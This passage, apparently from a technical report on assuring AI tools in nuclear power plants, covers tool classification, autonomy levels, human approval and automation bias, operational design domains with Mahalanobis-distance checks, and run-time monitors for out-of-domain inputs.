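A maintenance tool can affect a category A or B function without being connected to it. Bye points to latent failures, which are faults that maintenance staff leave behind and that stay hidden until the plant needs the equipment. For example, a standby cooling pump might develop a hidden fault once in 100 years on average. If staff test it every month, the chance that it is broken when needed is about 4 in 10,000. If they follow an AI tool's advice to test it once a year, the chance rises to about 50 in 10,000. The tool can't change a test interval that the licence sets, but licensees have more freedom over other maintenance.

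The danger is greater if the same tool advises on every standby pump. The plant has several pumps so that it stays safe if one fails, but the same bad advice could leave all of them broken. CNSC, ONR and US NRC raise the same concern about an AI system that several reactor sites share. The licensee should therefore assign a maintenance tool to a region based on the most important equipment its advice can affect, even if the tool runs on an office computer. A tool that advises on a standby cooling pump would be in region 3, and each recommendation would be thoroughly checked before anyone acts on it.

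A language model that the licensee approved for searching old incident reports can become part of the control loop even if nobody connects it to the control room. Bye describes online expert centres, where specialists away from the control room could change the process directly. If they consult the model, its answers influence the plant in real time. The same could happen if a control-room operator telephones an engineer who reads out the model's answer. Because a cable inspection would not detect either use, the function entry has to exclude real-time advice explicitly, and the licensee has to treat any such use as a new function with its own assessment.

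Adelard expects commercial products to contain more and more code written by language models. A valve controller with such code may not run any AI, and its program may be as short and readable as one written by a person. Engineers can then review and test it like other software, so the argument about the reliability of AI components doesn't apply directly. The weak point is the evidence about how the code was developed. If the same language model wrote both the code and its tests, both may contain the same misinterpretation of the specification.

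Standards for nuclear software already cover the tools that developers use, and CNSC, ONR and US NRC suggest them as a starting point for assessing AI tools. The regulators would consider whether a tool can introduce a fault or miss an existing one, and whether someone can verify its output by other means. A language model can introduce a fault when it writes code and miss one when it tests code. A licensee buying the valve controller would want to know who had independently checked the model's code against the specification.

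The licensee also has to ask whether the product contains a trained model. A sensor that uses a small neural network to correct its readings may look exactly like an older version that used a fixed formula. If the protection system relies on those readings, the AI is serving a category A function, whatever the supplier calls the product.

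## How much authority the tool may have

Two tools can serve the same function with different authority. One version of the pump tool might notify an engineer, while another might stop the pump. The licensee states in the authority entry of the operating boundary what the tool may do by itself and what a person must do before its output affects the plant.

### Levels of autonomy

Adelard sorts AI systems into four levels of autonomy. The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for fiscal years 2023 to 2027 has five, starting at level 0, where the plant uses no AI. The table matches them roughly and gives a reactor example of each.

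| Level | What the tool does | Example | Nearest US level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Supplies information that people interpret | Finds past reports about a pump | 1: insight |
| Advice | Suggests an action or points out something unusual; a person must accept any suggested action | Recommends a procedure after a fault | 2: collaboration |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions without approval; a person can step in | Adjusts one feedwater valve within a fixed range | 3: operation |
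| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out sequences of actions across several systems, with little oversight | Takes the reactor from shutdown to full power | 4: fully autonomous |

The two classifications match only roughly because Adelard looks at how far the tool's actions reach, while the NRC looks at how closely people are involved and whether the tool could affect safety. If an AI system started up a reactor while a crew watched, Adelard would call it fully autonomous, but it would fit level 3 in the US plan. Adelard would class a tool that recommends dates for painting work as advisory, while the NRC would put it at level 1, with other uses that can't affect the plant's safety, security or control. One product can also work at several levels, for example by retrieving procedures, suggesting a diagnosis and adjusting a valve. An operating boundary should therefore list each permitted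 action rather than give a level number.

A tool that seems only to provide information may be giving advice. Adelard counts predictive maintenance and the highlighting of unusual readings as advice, so the pump tool gives advice even if its notice recommends nothing. Information tools can mislead people by leaving something out. A control-room operator may notice a wrong temperature in a summary but is less likely to notice that an alarm is missing.

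A nuclear plant's protection system already trips the reactor without human approval. The NRC calls this automation because the system follows rules that engineers wrote in advance. In an autonomous system, training on data determines when the system acts and what it does. The difficulty with giving AI this authority therefore lies more in showing that its decisions are sound than in the lack of human approval.

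### Approving, vetoing and supervising

Suppose a tool proposes to open a feedwater valve further. If a control-room operator must approve each action, the valve stays where it is until the operator accepts the proposal. If the operator has a veto, the valve moves after, say, 30 seconds unless the operator cancels. If the operator only supervises, the valve moves at once, and the operator can see it move and correct it afterwards or switch the tool off.

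The choice matters most when the operator is busy with something else. The valve then stays where it is under an approval rule, but moves under the other two arrangements even though nobody has judged the proposal. Approval is safer where the plant can wait, but waiting is risky if a steam generator is running short of water.

Adelard considers human approval of all or key decisions the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses, though it may not suit rapid decisions. For more critical uses, or while staff are still learning a tool, it suggests a stricter arrangement in which the AI acts only on request and only on specified tasks.

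*Effects of Automation Level and Task Demands on Workload, Performance, and Trust*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports simulator studies for the NRC that compared giving operators a veto over automated actions with requiring their approval. Participants played reactor operators in three-person crews and worked through emergency procedures for a pressurised water reactor. With a veto, they responded faster on some tasks, but in some scenarios they felt more time pressure and a higher workload, particularly on the simpler tasks. One plausible reason is that a veto has a deadline. Participants' trust in the automation did not differ significantly overall between the two arrangements.

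### When "AI may advise, people decide" fails

Many proposals for AI in safety-critical work follow the rule that AI may advise but people decide, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The rule protects the plant only if the person deciding has the time, information and skill to reject bad advice. Adelard notes that a licensee may buy AI to get through more work or to employ less skilled staff. Either would make it harder for that person to reject bad advice.

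Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output instead of looking for independent evidence. It leads to errors of commission, such as replacing a healthy pump because the tool reported wear, and errors of omission, such as missing a worn bearing because the tool reported nothing.

Medicine has the largest body of controlled experiments on how AI advice affects people's decisions. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reviews them for the nuclear industry. In one randomised study, clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed written cases. Accurate AI advice raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement over biased advice alone.

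If those figures carried over to a tool that gave both accurate and biased advice, the harm would outweigh the benefit once 20 to 28 percent of the advice was biased. A plant would need a far lower share of biased advice, because the harm from one wrong action can be much greater than the benefit of a right one.

Other medical experiments found similar effects. Trainee doctors' accuracy in reading heart traces fell from 57 to 48 percent when researchers made the software give wrong readings. Across several studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 6 to 11 percent of cases after consulting software.

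Aviation experiments show that people misjudge how they will behave. Some pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert did shut one down in the simulator. A licensee therefore learns little by asking its staff whether they would check the tool's advice.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably.

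These results may overstate the problem for professionals doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine hired people online for small paid tasks and had them judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that did not find the bias gave experts tasks that fitted their work. Stein also finds experts less vulnerable than novices, though not immune. But short experiments cannot show how people behave after years with a tool that is nearly always right, when checking it has come to seem a waste of time.

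### Evidence from nuclear control rooms

Experiments with nuclear control-room crews show that advice can help, but they do not give a comparable figure for how often crews accept bad AI advice. In 1991, Halden researchers used a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the whole plant, to test a diagnostic program built from hand-written rules. The program improved the quality of the operators' diagnoses, according to *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System*. Idaho National Laboratory has since built a prototype that combines alarms and electronic procedures with a module that recommends actions to limit the effects of a fault, and has run two studies of it with three licensed crews.

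Researchers disagree about whether a higher degree of automation makes crews perform worse when the automation fails. The "lumberjack effect" hypothesis, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is that a higher degree of automation improves performance while the automation works but worsens it more when the automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this with licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator and found no such effect. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment was not a proper test.

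The dispute leaves a licensee without a reliable general prediction. In a separate exchange, Jamieson and Skraaning wrote that in twenty years of realistic simulator studies, models from human-factors research had been of little use in predicting performance. If they are right, a licensee can infer little about how its crews will work with a tool from the tool's assignment to the "advice" level. The licensee has to measure that with its own staff.

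### Turning the evidence into conditions

A licensee can define the tool's advisory role as a set of conditions, each with a test. If the tool fails a test, the licensee withdraws the tool's authority to advise until it passes.

The operating limits can set a minimum decision time so that crews can check the tool's advice before acting on it. To choose that minimum, the licensee times trained crews as they check a piece of advice without the tool's help. If nine in ten crews finish within eight minutes, the limits might allow advice only on decisions that can safely wait at least 15 minutes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of doctors examining tissue images, describes the evidence on whether time pressure increases automation bias as inconclusive. The minimum would be useful even if time pressure had no such effect, because a crew with three minutes cannot complete an eight-minute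 check.

Operators need an independent source to check the tool against. If the tool and the control-room display both use the same broken sensor, their readings will match but both be wrong. Engineers can trace the signals to find such overlaps, and trainers can feed the tool false readings in a simulator to see whether the crew finds the contradiction. In a pilot study, Murchison, Bruneau and colleagues gave two operators incorrect display information. The operators could still rely on the plant's safety systems and on correct use of the procedures to keep the simulated plant safe. With only two participants, the study shows that such a recovery is possible, but not how often it would happen.

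The design of the advice can make checking easier. Shin and Lee argue in *An Approach to Establishing Operator Trust Through an Explainable Diagnostic Model* that operators need more information to judge for themselves when a diagnosis is wrong. But explanations can also increase over-reliance. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, reports that they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A notice that names the bearing and the sensor is more useful than a paragraph of plausible reasoning, because a technician can take a reading there. The same summary reports that people rely less on bad advice if they have to record their own decision before seeing the AI's.

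**A measured rate of catching planted errors.** Trainers insert wrong advice among the real advice and count how much of it the staff reject. If a share $e$ of the tool's advice is wrong and the staff catch a share $c$ of the errors, the share of all advice that is both wrong and accepted is

$$e(1-c)$$

If 2 percent of the tool's advice were wrong and staff caught 90 percent of the errors, they would accept wrong advice in one of every 500 cases. Staff could catch every error by rejecting all the advice, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) also calls for measuring how often people leave correct output alone. The boundary needs a limit for each of these two rates.

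To show with 95 percent confidence that staff catch at least 90 percent of errors, the trainers need 29 planted errors with no misses, or 46 with one miss. This is far fewer than the thousands of demands needed to test a protection system, but a realistic test is slow because staff who see an error every few minutes will look harder than they would in normal work. If trainers plant one error in every 50 pieces of advice, and the tool gives ten a week, the 29 errors will take nearly three years. The licensee can shorten this by pooling results from several teams or running sessions in a simulator, though this makes the test less realistic. If the test takes place during real work, the trainers must withdraw each planted error before anyone acts on it.

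A second checker adds less protection than you would expect if the two people caught errors independently. In that case, two people who each catch 90 percent of errors would together miss only 1 percent. But in an experiment Stein cites, teams did no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag, perhaps because people assume that a colleague has already checked. In other experiments, people who felt personally accountable for the result made fewer errors, which is a reason to name the person who decides. The trainers should then test the whole team working together as it will on the job.

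Adelard argues that staff need to be able, in a sense, to do the AI's task themselves. They lose that ability if the tool always does it for them. Before installing the tool, the licensee can record how quickly and accurately staff diagnose faults. It can then repeat the exercise with the tool switched off, perhaps twice a year. If staff get slower or less accurate, they need more manual practice. The licensee should also deliberately make the tool fail in some sessions. According to Stein, pilots who experience such failures in training become less prone to automation bias than pilots who only hear warnings about them, though the bias does not disappear.

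### The case for more autonomy

Supporters of more autonomy can use the same experiments to argue that, if people lose vigilance and accept wrong advice, human approval may add delay without adding much safety. *To automate or not to automate*, a review of human-factors research, argues that either a person or the automation should control a task, and that anything in between only causes problems. But the review also recommends holding the technology back until it can take over completely, which counts against giving AI a task too early.

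Some evidence from outside the nuclear industry supports high automation. Balfe et al., in *Impact of Automation*, found that people in a complex control environment reported a lower workload as automation increased. Their performance varied least at the highest level of automation, although a middle level provided much of the benefit.

There is also an economic argument for autonomy. Filling one control-room post around the clock takes more than four people on 40-hour weeks, before leave and training. A small reactor sells less electricity to pay for them, and a remote one may struggle to recruit them. Speed is another argument, since Adelard expects AI to process large amounts of data faster than people can. Running a plant without a crew on site would also require changes to the rules. For example, US guidance covers clean air and low radiation in the control room, and Nuclear Engineering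 International suggests that guidance for autonomous plants could focus on protecting the equipment instead.

The Institute of Modern Physics, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has proposed building AI into a new reactor system from the start. Its *AI Road Map Unveiled to Advance Intelligent Nuclear Energy Systems* (2026) describes the "AI for ADANES" plan, which the institute presented in Shanghai in July 2026. ADANES, the Accelerator-Driven Advanced Nuclear Energy System, would breed fuel, transmute used fuel and generate power. The AI's five layers would cover shared data, physics-based models, control of physical systems, coordination of AI agents and "continuous evolution". It would serve the plant from design through to operation and maintenance. He Yuan, the technical director, said that combining data, physical models and expert knowledge is meant to reconcile opaque and unpredictable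 AI with the industry's strict safety requirements.

The reactor's core is subcritical, so the chain reaction dies away unless an accelerator keeps supplying neutrons. Switching off the accelerator therefore stops the chain reaction, whatever an AI controller has done to the power. But the fuel still gives off decay heat, so a controller that interfered with cooling could cause harm. If "continuous evolution" means learning during use, it would also raise the problem of testing a model that changes. The test plant for ADANES is still under construction, and in the announcement the institute does not specify which actions the AI could take without human approval.

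Critics of full autonomy worry most about situations that nobody foresaw. Developers usually give an autonomous system goals to reach and states to avoid, and Adelard expects those lists to have gaps in rare cases where any human reader would understand what was meant. An AI told to keep electrical output steady might run a damaged pump until it failed, because nobody had listed pump damage as a state to avoid. Engineers also cannot check every sequence of actions such a system might plan, so a monitor may be able to react only after the plant has entered an unsafe state.

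Andersen et al. (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, studied five licensed crews in simulated emergencies that the procedures did not fully cover, and found bias in the crews' decisions. This weakens any argument that treats the crew as a perfect backup, but it doesn't show that an AI system would have done better. An AI trained mostly on ordinary operation would have little experience of such emergencies.

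For now, Adelard would confine full autonomy to uses where every possible behaviour is safe, such as a robot in an enclosed space, and recommends first working out how to assure AI that has at most limited control. A licensee could likewise increase a single tool's authority in steps, starting by requiring the crew to approve every action and, if the tool performs well, later letting it act unless the crew vetoes the action. The approval records would show how often the crew rejected a proposal, but the licensee would also have to check whether the accepted proposals were right.

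## Which inputs and plant conditions the tool may be used for

A year of good results at full power gives a licensee little evidence about how a tool behaves during start-up. The licensee therefore has to specify the inputs and plant conditions for which staff may use the tool, even if it has little authority. Engineers call these the tool's operational design domain, or domain for short.

### Where the idea comes from

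The term "operational design domain" comes from road-vehicle safety, according to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026). *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) quotes a definition for automated driving that covers restrictions on surroundings, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road. For example, a carmaker might limit a lane-keeping system to motorways in daylight.

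A driver can easily follow a limit such as daylight-only use, but the carmaker may struggle to match it to the training data. For example, low winter sun counts as daylight but may produce camera images unlike any in the training set. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* points out that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions, and that limits on the vehicle and its surroundings do not always correspond to the limits of the data.

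*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates the possible gaps with a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training images may include too few examples. The model may also fail to learn a sign that the training images did cover. For the pump tool, the equivalents might be a start-up, unusually cold water at 45 percent power, and one pump whose normal vibration the model mistakes for wear. A written definition of the domain excludes only the start-up. The supplier has to measure how well the data cover the domain to find the cold-water gap, and test the model to find the misjudged pump.

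### A helicopter's domain as a testable requirement

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that estimates a helicopter's weight during take-off. Helicopters have no on-board weight sensor, and the current method is to add up deliberately pessimistic figures for the aircraft, crew, fuel and load.

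The network receives 14 flight measurements, such as speed, altitude and engine power. It uses 25 readings of each, taken twice a second. The domain sets a lower and an upper bound for each measurement, and every reading has to fall between them. If $P_{t,i}$ is the value of measurement $i$ at time step $t$, the condition is

$$\underline{P}_i \le P_{t,i} \le \overline{P}_i \qquad \text{for all 14 measurements and all 25 time steps}$$

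The engineers can make these bounds narrower than the sensors' own ranges where they have too little data or the model performs badly. They then turn the domain into a testable requirement that the software must mark its output as valid when the inputs are inside the domain and as invalid otherwise. The software applies a set of rules, which can combine measurements. For example, a rule can reject an estimate when one reading is below a certain limit and another is above a certain limit.

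Inside the domain, the average error must stay below 3 percent of the helicopter's maximum take-off weight. In tests it was 1.9 percent. The engineers also required a 99 percent probability that the average error across the whole domain would be within a twentieth of the test result. They calculated that this required more than 1,811 test samples, and they had 2,110. The calculation assumes that later flights resemble the test flights. It also covers only the average error, so a few flights could have much larger errors.

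Limits on individual readings can still allow strange inputs. The paper gives 0 to 90 metres per second as an example speed range, and a record in which the speed jumps from 0 to 90 in half a second would satisfy it. The design includes a second model to catch unfamiliar inputs, but Valot and colleagues leave its development to future work.

### Writing the domain for a plant tool

The helicopter network runs only during take-off, but a plant tool may run for months through changing conditions. The table shows a possible domain for the pump tool at a plant that refuels every 18 months. The figures are illustrative.

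| Condition | Possible limit | How often the plant is outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Plant mode | Operation at power; no start-up, shutdown or refuelling | About five weeks in every 18 months |
| Reactor power | 45–100% | A few days a year |
| Rate of change | Power steady to within 1% for the last 30 minutes | A few hours a week |
| Feedwater temperature | Within 5°C of the normal value for the current power | A few hours a year |
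| Sensors | All listed sensors pass their self-checks and are within their calibration dates | One or two days a year |
| Fuel cycle | Any point, because the tool uses no measurements from the core | Never |

The licensee can use the last column to work out how often technicians will have to take readings by hand. The supplier needs similar figures for conditions inside the domain to estimate the tool's failure probability.

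A tool that uses core measurements needs a limit on the rate of recent power changes as well as on power, because two plants with identical readings can be in different states. After a reactor reduces power, xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel for several hours. A reactor that dropped to 70 percent power an hour ago therefore behaves differently from one that has been at 70 percent for a week.

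The training data may also limit which combinations of events the tool can be used for. In *Graph Neural ODE Digital Twins for Control-Oriented Reactor Thermal-Hydraulic Forecasting*, Almukhametov, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast temperatures in an electrically heated test rig. In their simulated training runs, each change in power or flow took 10 seconds, and they kept successive changes at least 20 seconds apart because plants don't allow simultaneous control actions. But a fault can change power and flow together, so the domain would have to exclude such faults until someone had tested the model on them.

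The sensor entry should also specify how the plant processes each signal. Almukhametov and colleagues smoothed the rig's temperature readings before using them, which cut the scatter in the calculated rates of change by 40 to 50 percent at most sensors. If a plant fed raw readings to a model trained on smoothed ones, the model might respond to noise as if the temperature were changing.

A tool that monitors the core may be valid for only part of the fuel cycle, because the core changes over time. In a pressurised water reactor, staff lower the boron concentration as the fuel burns, and each refuelling changes the arrangement of the fuel. For *Machine learning for analysis of real nuclear plant data* (2022), Kollias, Yu and colleagues trained models to find vibrating fuel and other disturbances from neutron measurements. They matched their simulations to the state of the core when the real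 measurements were taken, including how far the fuel had burned. A licensee with such a tool would have to state which part of the fuel cycle the simulations are valid for, and recheck the simulations after refuelling.

### Why separate ranges are not enough

The table links the feedwater temperature to reactor power because a temperature that is normal at full power may be abnormal at half power. Many plant measurements are linked in this way, including reactor power and the temperature difference across the reactor vessel.

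Suppose engineers standardise these two measurements, so that 0 is the average and 2 is two standard deviations above it. Their correlation is 0.95, where 1 would mean they always move exactly together. If the domain allows each measurement to range from −2.5 to 2.5, it accepts both (2, 2) and (2, −2).

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from the average, allowing for how much each variable normally varies and how the variables move together. For a point $x$, with average $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ (a table of those variations), its square is

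$$D^2 = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)$$

For two standardised variables $a$ and $b$ with correlation $\rho$, this becomes

$$D^2 = \frac{a^2 - 2\rho ab + b^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

The two points then give

$$D^2(2,2) = \frac{4 - 7.6 + 4}{0.0975} \approx 4.1, \qquad D^2(2,-2) = \frac{4 + 7.6 + 4}{0.0975} = 160$$

If the data follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, 99 percent of points have a squared distance below 9.2. The first point is therefore within the usual range, and the second is far outside it.

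At (2, 2), the reactor is at high power and the water is picking up a lot of heat, as it should. At (2, −2), power appears high but the temperature difference is small. A temperature sensor may have failed, the power detectors may be reading too high, or the power may have risen so fast that the temperature has not caught up. In Pai's terms, this point would be in-domain, because it satisfies the stated ranges, but not in-distribution. Pai wants the system around a model to keep out-of-domain and out-of-distribution inputs from reaching it.

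The points with a squared distance below 9.2 form a narrow ellipse. The tightest separate limits that contain it form a square, and the ellipse fills only a quarter of that square. With ten variables, the equivalent region fills about 0.25 percent of its box, even if the variables are uncorrelated. A domain defined only by separate ranges can therefore consist mostly of combinations that the plant never produces in normal operation.

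A joint limit is also useful for tools that recommend settings. *Domain-Informed Operation Excellence of Gas Turbine System with Machine Learning* (Ashraf and Alshehri, 2025) adds a limit on Mahalanobis distance to a program that searches for the best operating conditions of a gas turbine. Ashraf and Alshehri argue that the program may otherwise recommend conditions that the plant cannot achieve.

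*Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) compares joint and separate measures on a model that predicts how a severe accident develops, using 1,100 simulated accidents kept out of training. The model's errors tended to be larger when the predicted plant states were further from the training data in Mahalanobis distance, the joint measure, with a rank correlation of 0.58. The share of predicted values outside each variable's usual band had a correlation of −0.15 with the errors, so it did not work as a warning of large errors. When the measures were applied to the true plant states and an earlier version of the model, the correlation was 0.57 for the separate bands and 0.70 for Mahalanobis distance.

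Mahalanobis distance can also miss inputs unlike the training data, because it assumes that the data form a single ellipse-shaped cloud. Data from a plant that is either at full power or shut down form two clouds, and an ellipse drawn around both includes the empty space between them. The licensee can use a separate ellipse for each plant mode, or measure the distance to the nearest training examples. Jeong and colleagues found that a nearest-neighbour measure tracked the errors of the earlier version of their model even better, with a correlation of 0.79.

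### Measuring how well the data cover the domain

A simple way to measure coverage is to divide each variable into bands and count the combinations of bands that contain data. All the variables together give too many combinations to fill, but a supplier can take the variables two at a time. Ten variables with five bands each then give 1,125 combinations, which is a realistic number to check. Engineers sort the empty combinations into those that are physically impossible and those that need more data. This method misses gaps that appear only when three or more variables combine.

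Carmakers often use classification trees, which split the possible test inputs into classes and subclasses. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* calls tree-like structures too limited for complex domains and proposes describing domains with probabilities instead.

A dataset can also cover more than 99 percent of a plant's operating time and still contain too few records of a rare condition. If start-up takes two days in every 18 months, 1,000 records drawn at random from the plant's history will contain about four from start-up, which is far too few to test a tool for that condition. A licensee therefore needs to know how much data there is for each condition, as well as the share of operating time covered.

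*Research on an intelligent fault diagnosis method for nuclear power plants* (2024) trained and tested its model on a narrow range of plant conditions. The data came from a simulator of the CPR1000, a Chinese pressurised water reactor, and covered normal operation and three types of accident with 20 break sizes each. Every run was at 100 percent power, and all the faults were in the first of three coolant loops. The training, validation and test data all came from these runs, so even a perfect test score would be no evidence that the model can diagnose a break in the second loop or at half power. The IAEA advises against assuming anything about a model's performance beyond the range of its test data.

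### Why accidents are the hardest conditions to cover

Safety functions matter most in accidents, for which plants have hardly any data. If an accident happens once in 1,000 years at one reactor, a fleet of 50 similar reactors would have one about every 20 years. Developers would then have a single recording, from a plant with its own worn parts and sensor errors. *Anomaly Detection for Asynchronous Multivariate Time Series of Nuclear Power Plants* describes severe accidents as extremely rare in real operation and combines simulated accidents with data from one real fault.

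Smaller faults are more common, but the records may not identify them. Kollias and colleagues note that engineers seldom know which disturbances are present in a commercial reactor core. Research reactors can supply some real measurements. *Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* (2025), for instance, uses data from PUR-1, a research reactor at Purdue University. But a small research reactor cannot reproduce most accidents at a power plant.

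The shortage of fault examples affects some tools more than others. A tool that learns normal behaviour and reports departures from it can train on years of ordinary records, but its developers still need examples of faults to measure how many it would miss. A tool that names the type of accident also needs them for training.

The IAEA prefers data from the plant itself for testing. Laboratory data are its next choice, partly because technicians can break components on purpose. It considers simulated data suitable for early development but not ideal for testing. A developer who tests on simulated data alone needs a stronger justification, including reasonable assurance that the model is not responding to quirks of the simulator. If a test mixes several kinds of data, the IAEA wants a separate result for the plant data.

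### What simulators can and cannot supply

A simulator can produce thousands of variations on an accident, with the correct answer for each, and can calculate temperatures in places without sensors. But it leaves out any physics that its developers simplified. Almukhametov and colleagues found that their simulator's results diverged from the test rig's as power rose, because the simulator did not capture how water mixed in the heating chamber or how the rig lost heat to the room.

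Jeong and colleagues tested their model only on simulated accidents. They used 11,000 simulations of a South Korean reactor design, the OPR1000, after it loses the water that cools its pumps and other equipment. The model predicts ten quantities over 72 hours in 15-minute steps. The researchers scored its predictions for each of the 1,100 unseen accidents on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than using each quantity's average over that accident. The median score was 0.94, but the score was below zero for 3.2 percent of the accidents.

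The model was weakest where accurate predictions would be most useful. An earlier version had a median score of 0.61 for the quantities staff use to make decisions in an accident, compared with 0.90 for all ten quantities. The model also usually predicted too low a value when a quantity was rising dangerously.

Jeong and colleagues also gave the model the times when pumps started or failed and when staff took emergency measures. When they instead held these equipment states at their initial values, the earlier version's median score fell from 0.90 to −4.68. Nobody has a full list of those times during a real accident. The model's domain would therefore have to require a known sequence of equipment events, which limits the model to studies done away from the control room. Jeong and colleagues recommend the same restriction and make no claims about other accidents, plants or simulators.

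Almukhametov and colleagues tested their model on a physical rig as well as in simulation. They first trained it on simulated runs. On unseen simulated runs, its temperature forecasts were off by an average of 1.2°C after one minute and 3.7°C after five, at the points where the rig has sensors. They then adjusted the model with 30 five-minute recordings from the rig, used nine more to check the adjustment, and kept one for the final test. In that recording, the heater went from 0 to 10 kilowatts, then to 5 and 7. The measured temperatures stayed within the model's uncertainty bands.

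This result shows that a few real recordings can help a model trained on a simulator follow real equipment. A single test cannot show how often the model would fail. The rig also has no chain reaction and runs near atmospheric pressure. The model estimated temperatures at five places without sensors as well, but nobody could check those estimates.

Kollias and colleagues trained their models on simulated disturbances, then adapted them to real measurements from two power reactors, one Swiss and one German. The real measurements had no labels showing whether a disturbance was present, so the researchers had no correct answers to check the models' results against. The work was part of CORTEX, an EU project on monitoring reactor cores. *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, published by CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service, says that the project had to modify its methods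 to use them on real data.

A licensee could record whether the evidence for each condition in the domain comes from the plant, a test rig or a simulator. Staff would then rely on the tool only where the evidence includes real measurements from equipment like their own. The IAEA suggests that the system could block a tool, or prompt control-room operators to take over, where tests show the tool to be unreliable. For example, the feedwater pumps may slow down or stop within minutes of a reactor trip. If the supplier has only simulated data for worn bearings in those minutes, the pump tool should display "cannot judge" until the plant is back at steady power.

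## Detecting that the tool has left its domain

The pump tool can display "cannot judge" at the right moment only if a separate check detects that conditions have left its domain. This check is called a run-time monitor because it runs while staff use the tool. A monitor may compare the plant's condition with the written domain, compare the inputs with the training data, or look for signs of trouble inside the model. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* treats these as complementary, because a model can fail on inputs that satisfy the written domain and resemble its training data.

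### Range and sensor checks

The simplest monitor applies the written domain as a list of rules. Before each run of the pump tool, it would check the reactor's power, how steady that power has been, and the sensors' self-checks. Engineers can read and test these rules like other conventional software. The rules also catch crude data errors, such as Hodge and colleagues' example of a software module that assumes Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. The module would then read feedwater at 220°C as 428°C, far above any sensible limit.

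Range checks miss wrong readings that stay within the limits, such as those from a vibration sensor stuck at a normal value. A healthy sensor's readings always vary a little, so a rule can flag readings that change too little, but engineers have to think of adding it. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) tested a detector that treated only fast changes as suspicious. The detector rated stuck sensors as less suspicious than healthy ones and could not distinguish readings with a constant error from correct ones.

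### Distance, reconstruction error and disagreement

A distance monitor calculates how far each new input is from the training data, for example as a Mahalanobis distance, and rejects inputs beyond a threshold. This catches unusual combinations of readings that are each normal on their own. It misses familiar inputs that the model gets wrong, and it rejects unfamiliar ones that the model would have handled. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small neural network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these changes, the network kept the pole balanced even though the motion was very different from the training runs.

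Another method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. When trained on normal data, it should reconstruct normal inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The monitor rejects inputs with a large reconstruction error, which is the difference between the input and its reconstruction.

Kgolobe, Bokov and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Measured Neutron Flux Profiles*, tested autoencoders on measurements from 92 operating cycles of SAFARI-1, a South African research reactor. At the start of each cycle, staff insert copper wires into the core by hand and later measure the wires' radioactivity to find how the neutrons were distributed. A badly inserted wire gives a misleading profile. At the four core positions tested, the autoencoders caught 50 to 73 percent of the abnormal profiles, and 67 to 89 percent of their alarms were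 correct. The results were better at the two central positions than at the edge, where the signals are weaker and noisier. These figures may overstate the method's performance, because the researchers chose each alarm threshold to give the best score on profiles already labelled as normal or abnormal, and a plant has no such labels for conditions that have never occurred there.

*Explainable Unsupervised Multi-Anomaly Detection and Temporal Localization in Nuclear Times Series Data* describes two other weaknesses. The reconstruction error from a real fault can fall within the normal scatter, and one faulty sensor can distort the reconstructed values of healthy sensors, so staff cannot tell which one to check. The researchers added a mechanism that weights sensors and moments in time, and used it to locate the faulty readings among four radiation detectors at the PUR-1 research reactor.

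Engineers can also train several copies of a model from different random starting points and reject inputs on which the copies disagree. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (2026) did this with five networks that predict how fast the plasma in a fusion device becomes unstable. The networks disagreed more on inputs further from the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.73, and their errors grew as the disagreement grew. However, copies trained on the same records can easily share a mistake, which disagreement cannot reveal. Different ways of estimating a network's uncertainty can also give different error bands, as Wu, Moloko and colleagues (2025) report for nuclear simulation data in *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications*.

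### Conformal prediction

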